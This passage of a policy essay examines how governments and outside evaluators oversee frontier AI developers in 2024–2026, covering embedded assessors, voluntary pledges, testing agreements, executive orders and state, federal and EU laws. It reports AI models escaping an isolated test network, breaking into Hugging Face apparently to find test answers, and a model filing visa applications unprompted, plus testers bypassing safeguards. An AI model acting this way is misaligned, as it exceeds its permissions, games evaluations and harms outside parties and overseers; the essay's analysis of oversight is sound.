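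OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The agreed scope may matter more than OpenAI's powers to redact or request a delay, since an assessor can hardly report a problem in a part of the company it has no right to examine.

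The harshest criticism came before either company had announced its terms. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it.

METR's own statements support the first objection. It has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and many of those know each other. Britain had the same problem when it investigated the Windscale fire, though METR is at least a separate organisation from the company it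 inspects.

The objection about staffing may become less serious. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should pay for many evaluators, although it now has two leading companies to assess in addition to its other research. It also reported two security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a company that shares secrets with outside evaluators has to consider how well those evaluators can protect them.

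The last objection is the most convincing. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings, because the law requires them to be there. The AEC's contractors also agreed to inspections, but Congress had required that clause in their contracts. Nobody requires Anthropic to keep METR. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but the company would be more willing to accept that embarrassment if the report described a problem that could cost it billions.

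Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as their access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### Do pledges lead to law or delay it?

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. Amodei had published his proposal for embedded evaluators by the middle of September 2026. Two weeks later six companies signed the accord, and just over two weeks after that METR's team was starting work at Anthropic. Congress spent most of a year on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, even though the government already owned everything the new agency would manage.

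Companies and officials have also often presented the pledges as a step towards law. The companies that signed in 2023 said they intended to follow their commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as something to do "now" while officials moved "urgently on regulatory action". The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, welcomed the pledges in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped they would lead to binding rules. In 2026 OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* listed the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" for national rules on frontier safety.

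A pledge lets companies and officials find out what works before it becomes law. A company that has promised to do something will also struggle to convince Congress that it is impossible. Companies that keep an expensive promise have a reason to want a law that makes their less careful competitors pay the same costs.

But the 2026 accord commits its signers only weakly to legislation. According to the text in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), they say only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They did not agree on who would decide this, or when. Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord a start, and Amodei said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility"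 for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

Critics can reply that more than three years passed between the first White House pledge and the accord, and that the government's response to what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet was to ask for another pledge. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Voters and legislators who believe the company has acted have less reason to demand a law.

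It is hard to show that the pledges caused the delay. The Biden administration was already preparing an executive order when it announced the first commitments, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted that week. It later issued an order with some mandatory requirements, so the pledges did not stop it from regulating. A later administration rescinded the order. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules before the accord and would probably have continued to do so without it. In both cases the government's preferences seem to explain more than the companies' pledges do, although the accord gives a president who dislikes regulation something to offer instead.

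The 2023 commitments outlived the executive order, but that is weak evidence for preferring promises to rules, because a company can easily leave a promise in place when nobody checks whether it is keeping it. Embedded assessors will be a better test of whether voluntary arrangements last, because they place a burden on the companies. The accord did not prompt Anthropic's arrangement with METR, since Amodei had committed to it earlier in September. OpenAI announced its agreements about seven weeks after signing, so the accord may have influenced them.

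## Government testing of AI models by agreement

METR can study Anthropic's models from the inside because Anthropic invited it, and the US government's testers need an invitation too. In 2023 the Commerce Department founded the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Its job was to test AI models and write guidelines for using them safely, according to Neowin's *The U.S. AI Safety Institute will have early access to new models*. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

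The US testing centre takes its instructions from the commerce secretary. It cannot compel access, so it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It also has no authority to restrict a model, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

The centre is small, with funding of $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The nuclear utilities gave INPO, their own inspectorate, slightly more than that for 1980, before adjusting for inflation. METR raised about seven times as much in commitments in six months of 2026. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

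### What companies agree to

The institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to provide its major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies and the institute would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. MeriTalk reported that the institute planned to give the companies feedback jointly with its British counterpart. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding.

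On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The version on sale will normally refuse to help someone attack a power grid, so its test results reflect its safeguards as well as its abilities. Testing a version without safeguards shows what a criminal could do with the model after bypassing them or stealing its weights. Testers need the developer's help to get such a version if the model's weights are secret.

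Experts from elsewhere in government can take part in the tests, and they give the centre regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Companies can use the results to improve their products, but they don't have to. The public learns only what the centre publishes. By August 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its reports, so Congress began asking why.

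These arrangements have two gaps. Meta was not among the five companies in the 2024 and 2026 announcements, although it was one of the three that disclosed that their models had reached outside systems. The agreements, as NIST describes them, also give access only to models, while METR's evaluators at Anthropic have workspace and internal tools as well. These should make it easier to find out how the company uses a model before anyone outside the company has it.

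### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials began to consider whether the government should see such models before anyone else did. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out in full. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

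1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
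4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The definition depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the process. The US testing centre could still examine such a model under a testing agreement.

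An earlier version of the order would have asked for 90 days. Trump cancelled it about two weeks before he signed the new one, after the industry complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* attributes much of the change to David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI chief but still advised the president. An unnamed source told Axios that Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the process voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. This looks like a private industry using its influence to weaken oversight, one of the ways ownership could matter. But Trump himself said the earlier version could have hurt American competitiveness, so he might have weakened it anyway.

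Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for a clause stating that nothing in that section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause prevents officials from using the order as authority for such a requirement, but does not affect powers they already have under other laws. It is therefore narrower than Defense One suggests in describing it as forbidding agencies to impose these requirements. In any case, as Just Security points out, Trump would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create a licensing system.

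Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, two jobs that critics would like to separate. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. She proposes that research centres the government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres already have the necessary staff and secure buildings, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

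### The June shutdown

The administration signed an order that called the process voluntary. Ten days later, it issued an export control order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the second order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

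The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials verbally described a way to get past Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen the model find this way were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before issuing the order.

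Anthropic had a testing agreement at the time. In the weeks before it launched Fable, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The order came despite this cooperation. Amazon's warning had gone to the Treasury secretary, whose department does not test AI models. It is unclear whether the US testing centre had found the same weakness earlier, or what it thought of the evidence.

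Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, after negotiating terms in private. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The government used a law to obtain these promises, which the testing centre had no power to demand. Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations.

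OpenAI was more accommodating, or perhaps more cautious after seeing what had happened to its rival. On 26 June it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to do so. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

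### A framework that stayed secret

The agencies finished designing the voluntary process by the 1 August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would come to discuss it the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A small developer could therefore be judged by rules it had not seen, even though its largest competitors had read them.

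The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a participating company could still share a model with other governments. The last question matters to the UK institute, which tests American models.

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because any company thinking of declining a request has seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June, before the framework existed.

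They are probably right about the pressure. But a secret request is worse than a licence for nearly everyone except the officials making it. The company that built the Fermi reactor in the 1950s knew which law it had to satisfy, and the unions that opposed the reactor could demand a hearing and challenge the permit in court. Executive Order 14409 gives nobody a right to sue, and outsiders cannot object to an approval they don't know about. Conner worries that a president could give a model to one political party before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under the present arrangements.

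### Who directs the testers

By June 2026 several offices were involved in overseeing frontier models. Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that while he was abroad at a summit the following week, the testing centre's director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington, as was the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

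Ownership partly explains the contrast with 1946. Truman could put the whole nuclear program under one agency because the government owned it. In 2026 the government had no AI program of that kind, and each office used the powers it already had. Still, the president could have told one office to take the lead, and the rivalry between his officials had little to do with who owned the models.

In October the White House moved to tighten its control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's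 officials to report to it informally.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that would embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it needs. The arrangement might also help a tester's warning reach someone who can act on it. But the centre had already stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders could not easily tell if someone had changed a finding. The White House does not own any AI companies, but it has made American leadership in AI one of its main goals. This gives it the same conflict of interest as Britain's Atomic Energy Authority and the AEC, which promoted nuclear power while judging its safety.

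### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department. Like the US centre, it has no legal right to see a company's model before release, and most leading developers are in another country. Its budget is about eight times the US centre's, even though Britain, according to the Associated Press story, is much less known for frontier technology.

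The British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to get past its built-in safeguards and usually succeeded, as they had with other companies' models. The results were useful, but the institutes didn't publish them until November, about four weeks after the model went on sale.

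Testing many models over several years can show more than testing one. In December 2025 the UK institute reported that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had examined. But when it compared two models released six months apart, the later one's safeguards took about forty times as much expert effort to get past. A company studying only its own products could not have made such a comparison across the industry. How much of the improvement came from the institute's feedback is harder to determine, because companies were also working on their safeguards for their own reasons.

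One institute has eight times the money of the other and has continued to publish, while the other has stopped. Private ownership of the models cannot explain either difference, because both governments depend on the consent of largely the same private companies. Congress could increase the US centre's budget without changing who owns the models, and OpenAI has asked policymakers for such an increase.

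### A dangerous discovery a week before release

Suppose a company plans to release a model in a week, and testers at the US centre discover that a version without safeguards can break into a water utility's control system without human help. The company believes its safeguards will prevent this and wants to keep to its schedule.

| What the government might want to do | Can it do so without the company's consent? |
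|---|---|
| Alert other agencies and strengthen the systems at risk | Yes, within any confidentiality terms it has accepted |
| Stop using the company's products itself | Yes |
| Bar foreign nationals from using the model | Yes, by an export control order, although the reach of that law is unsettled |
| Prosecute people who use the model to break into computers | Yes, once they have committed a crime |
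| Postpone the release or limit it to trusted partners | No, it can only ask |
| Have the company improve the safeguards and submit the model again | No, it can only ask |
| Inspect the company's internal records or its other models | No, it can only ask |

The testers can do little more than explain what they found and recommend a delay. In 1948 the AEC's reactor safeguard committee had no formal powers either, but the agency it advised owned the reactor and could move it away from Chicago. In this example the centre would have to persuade either the company or another part of the government.

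A company that refused to wait would face no formal penalty, because it has no licence that the government could withdraw and could not be fined under a memorandum that is not legally binding. But it might lose government contracts. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, although their dispute was not about a test result and Anthropic's case is still in court. Refusing to wait would also risk an export control order, which could cut off American customers as well as foreign ones if the company could not check their nationality.

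The company cannot judge the size of that risk because it does not know what the government considers dangerous enough for an order. This could make a company too cautious about a minor flaw or not cautious enough about a serious one. The Atlantic Council article recommends publishing criteria that separate a bug the company can fix from a national security emergency, together with a notice period and a way to appeal. Some members of Congress would go further and create a legal power to block dangerous models.

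A week is also less time than it sounds if the developer has already given the model to trusted partners, because the dangerous version may be on other organisations' computers, or at least available to their staff. The testers could have found the problem earlier if the government had received the model 30 days before those partners did. But the order gives the government "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer only two days.

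### Consent or compulsion

One argument for testing by agreement is that it can begin without waiting for Congress. The institute signed its first agreements within about a year of its founding, and had tested dozens of models before Congress passed any law requiring such tests. In June 2026 Axios described Congress as "frozen on AI" with elections approaching. The agreements are also easy to adapt. NIST says it drafted the latest ones to respond to rapid advances. Legislators would have to decide in advance what a developer must hand over, and might choose badly.

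Companies have also let officials examine unreleased models with the safeguards removed, which many businesses would resist if the government demanded it. The Atlantic Council article warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can lead to a ban. It therefore recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on information that companies volunteer.

It is reasonable to worry that compulsion would make companies less candid, but the nuclear industry's experience suggests that it need not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, yet owners still let INPO carry out more intrusive inspections, and INPO voluntarily shared reports with the commission. Congress could similarly require AI companies to provide basic information and leave deeper collaboration to agreements.

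The case against relying on consent is strongest when a company has something to hide or has not noticed a problem. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and the rest in August. The department had not processed any of them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, months after the first application. The government's account of what happened came from the company.

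Testing a model before release would not necessarily have caught this, because Anthropic was still testing the model responsible. To learn about such incidents reliably, the government would need information about what companies do with models internally. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says voluntary reports have proven insufficient. He wants companies to be required to report incidents and the government to have the power to investigate serious ones.

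The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure by announcing that all AI companies must report incidents immediately. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," said the leaders of its Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate AI policy. They named no penalty for failing to report, and they cited only one agreement with the companies, a memorandum of understanding that is apparently the September 2026 accord. If that is the legal basis, the government has declared a voluntary commitment mandatory without gaining any new way to enforce it.

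A company can also cooperate fully with testing and then ignore the results, because the agreements, as NIST describes them, leave improvements to the company. If a safety problem is easy to fix, the company will probably fix it, since it does not want its product to cause a disaster. But if acting on a finding would delay a major release while competitors go ahead with theirs, the company's interests diverge from the public's, and the testers can only try to persuade the company to act.

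Even some developers think voluntary agreements are not enough. In its statement criticising the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had good reason to want such a process. It had already given the government access to its model, yet it lost the right to sell the model for more than two weeks, based on evidence it had mostly heard by phone or in conversation.

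## Binding laws on private AI developers

Private ownership has not limited governments to asking for cooperation, since several AI developers are under special legal duties. The US government imposed a duty to report in October 2023, three months after the first White House pledges, and California and the European Union now have laws in force. Most of these rules require companies to disclose what they are doing. A power to stop a release has been much harder to enact, at least in the United States.

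### The reporting duty of October 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110, to demand information from companies developing very powerful models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government question companies about industries important to national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer can go to prison for up to a year.

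A company had to report its plans for training such a model, how it protected the work from theft, who held the model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because officials worried that even a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen.

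Computing power is a convenient measure because developers have to plan it in advance, so officials can tell which models will be covered before anyone builds them. But it measures danger only indirectly. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

The White House said in January 2024 that companies had begun reporting. That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months.

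Biden's order shows that governments can compel private AI developers to act, not only ask them to. Within about three months, and without a new law, the government was requiring companies to hand over information about their most valuable property. But the order gave it no power to stop a model, and the next president could revoke the order with a signature. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it, so its end owed more to an election than to who owned the models.

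### How SB 1047 became SB 53

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a written safety plan, the ability to shut their models down completely, and a yearly outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm.

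Company lobbying changed the bill that summer. After Anthropic wrote to them in July, legislators made two changes that it wanted. They dropped a proposed state office that would have supervised frontier models, and they removed a provision letting the attorney general sue over poor safety practices before these had caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owns a competitor, supported it.

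Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He signed a law with the same computing threshold a year later, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. The opponents he had listened to before the veto included companies and several Democratic members of Congress from California, among them Zoe Lofgren.

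Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders verify these disclosures, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. Three weeks later, Wiener added much of this to SB 53, a smaller bill he had introduced in January.

The bill's July text still required independent audits from 2030, but the version the legislature passed in September did not. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, and KQED reports that Newsom signed it only after legislators softened it to overcome industry pushback. Anthropic endorsed the final version.

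| Date | Step | Time since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | – |
| August 2024 | The legislature passes it | 7 months |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it | 1 month |
| June 2025 | The experts publish their final report | 8½ months |
| July 2025 | Wiener rewrites SB 53 | 3 weeks |
| September 2025 | The legislature passes SB 53 and Newsom signs it | Just under 3 months |
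| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | 3 months |

The whole process took almost 23 months, and the veto and the expert report account for more than nine of them. That does not look slow for a first law of its kind. The time matters less than what California lost along the way: the supervising office, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the duty to be able to shut a model down, and the audits.

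### The laws in California, New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to look more like California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million, but they also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

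The European Union's AI Act is older and stricter. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and legislators later added duties for general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising start-ups to protect, and France's Mistral had lobbied hard. The duties stayed in the law and took effect in August 2025.

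| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What they must disclose | To the public, a safety framework and a report on each new model; to the state, serious incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | To the public, a summary of training data; to regulators, technical documents and serious incidents |
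| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Yes |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |

Under the European law, the Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a developer that refuses. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $150 million.

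The EU has these powers, which the US testing centre lacks, over private companies that are mostly foreign. The Commission has been able to fine them for only a few months, so nobody knows yet how willing it is to do so. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the main duties for general-purpose models.

The EU also offered developers a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies are still bound by the Act, whereas a company that rejects a White House pledge has no obligations under it.

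California's law works partly by making companies keep their own promises. A large developer must write and publish a safety framework and then follow it, but it can change the framework if it publishes its reasons. This is a weakness, because companies have backed away from such promises before. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in dangerous circumstances.

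Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken it with a new coding model. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports the company's denial. A more serious problem appeared in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated network, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test answers.

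OpenAI did not have to report this incident to California. The state requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and according to KQED, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports go to the state's emergency office, and the public may never hear about them.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing and to meet higher security standards. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks such rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller ones would struggle to pay for compliance. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier about the burden on small firms. Kimura also accepts that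 the protections may be necessary, and a company could support them for both reasons.

California then turned to its general laws. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, citing state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on the first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. In the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he called the attack the result of "unsafe experiments". He alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

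Bonta probably could not have brought this case against a federal laboratory, because states generally cannot sue the federal government or regulate its operations without its consent. Because OpenAI was privately owned, it was subject to state laws written long before AI models existed.

### Three drafts in Congress

Congress debated for much of 2025 whether to stop states from regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wanted a moratorium on state AI laws and proposed denying states that regulated AI money from a $42 billion broadband fund. He and another Republican agreed to shorten the ban to five years and allow rules on child safety, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025). The Senate still removed the moratorium from Trump's tax and budget bill almost unanimously, according to a later Fox News report, though Cruz said the White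 House was still driving talks on the idea.

By 2026, members of both parties were offering something in exchange for preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, and those that broke the safety rules could be liable for up to $1 million a day. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

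Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also suggests that the draft could displace all three laws.

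Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said preemption would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan came back on 23 July with a bill devoted to frontier models. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. In the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order reappears, and a company's duties grow with its size:

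- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include any loss of control of a model, whether or not it hurt anyone, so a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would probably count.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.
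- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need continuous assessment by an organisation that the Commerce Department had licensed.

Under the bill, large developers would have to register with the department by filing a form and paying a fee. Unlike reactor owners, they would not need a license, although the government would license the inspectors.

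The inspectors would have much more independence than METR has at Anthropic. A very large developer would have to give them access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, they would send a report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The company could redact only the public version, and officials could review whether it had removed too much. The company would still choose and pay its assessor, as companies do with financial auditors, which gives the assessor some reason to be lenient.

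The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use by provisional order if he made a preliminary determination that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The company would usually have a chance to respond first, but in an emergency the secretary could act without notice. The order would lapse after 45 days at most unless he replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and be renewable. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could spend up to ten years in prison.

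If testers found a week before a release that a model could break into a water utility, the secretary could halt the release that day, provided the danger qualified as a catastrophic risk. That means a material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

Companies would gain some protection against a repeat of the export control order that took Anthropic's models offline. The secretary would have to give reasons for an order and explain how the company could get it lifted. No other official, including the president, could cite an imminent catastrophic risk as grounds for restricting a model by other means. But a president could perhaps still use export law by citing a lesser danger. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it. A model could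 therefore be off the market for up to 45 days before a judge considered most objections, compared with the 18 days that Anthropic's Fable was unavailable.

The bill would permanently bar states from putting new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting where catastrophic risk is involved. These subjects are narrower than the "development" of AI covered in the June draft, but the bill has no three-year limit. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws like the ones Bonta is using. Their attorneys general could also sue under the federal rules.

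The bill went to committee on the day Obernolte introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it there in September.

Cruz, majority leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were meanwhile leading Senate negotiations on a separate bill. At one point they were close to proposing it, but disagreements with one private company, Anthropic, put the bipartisan agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted companies to have to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions. In June Anthropic had publicly supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair process, so it may have objected only to the form of the Commerce Department's power.

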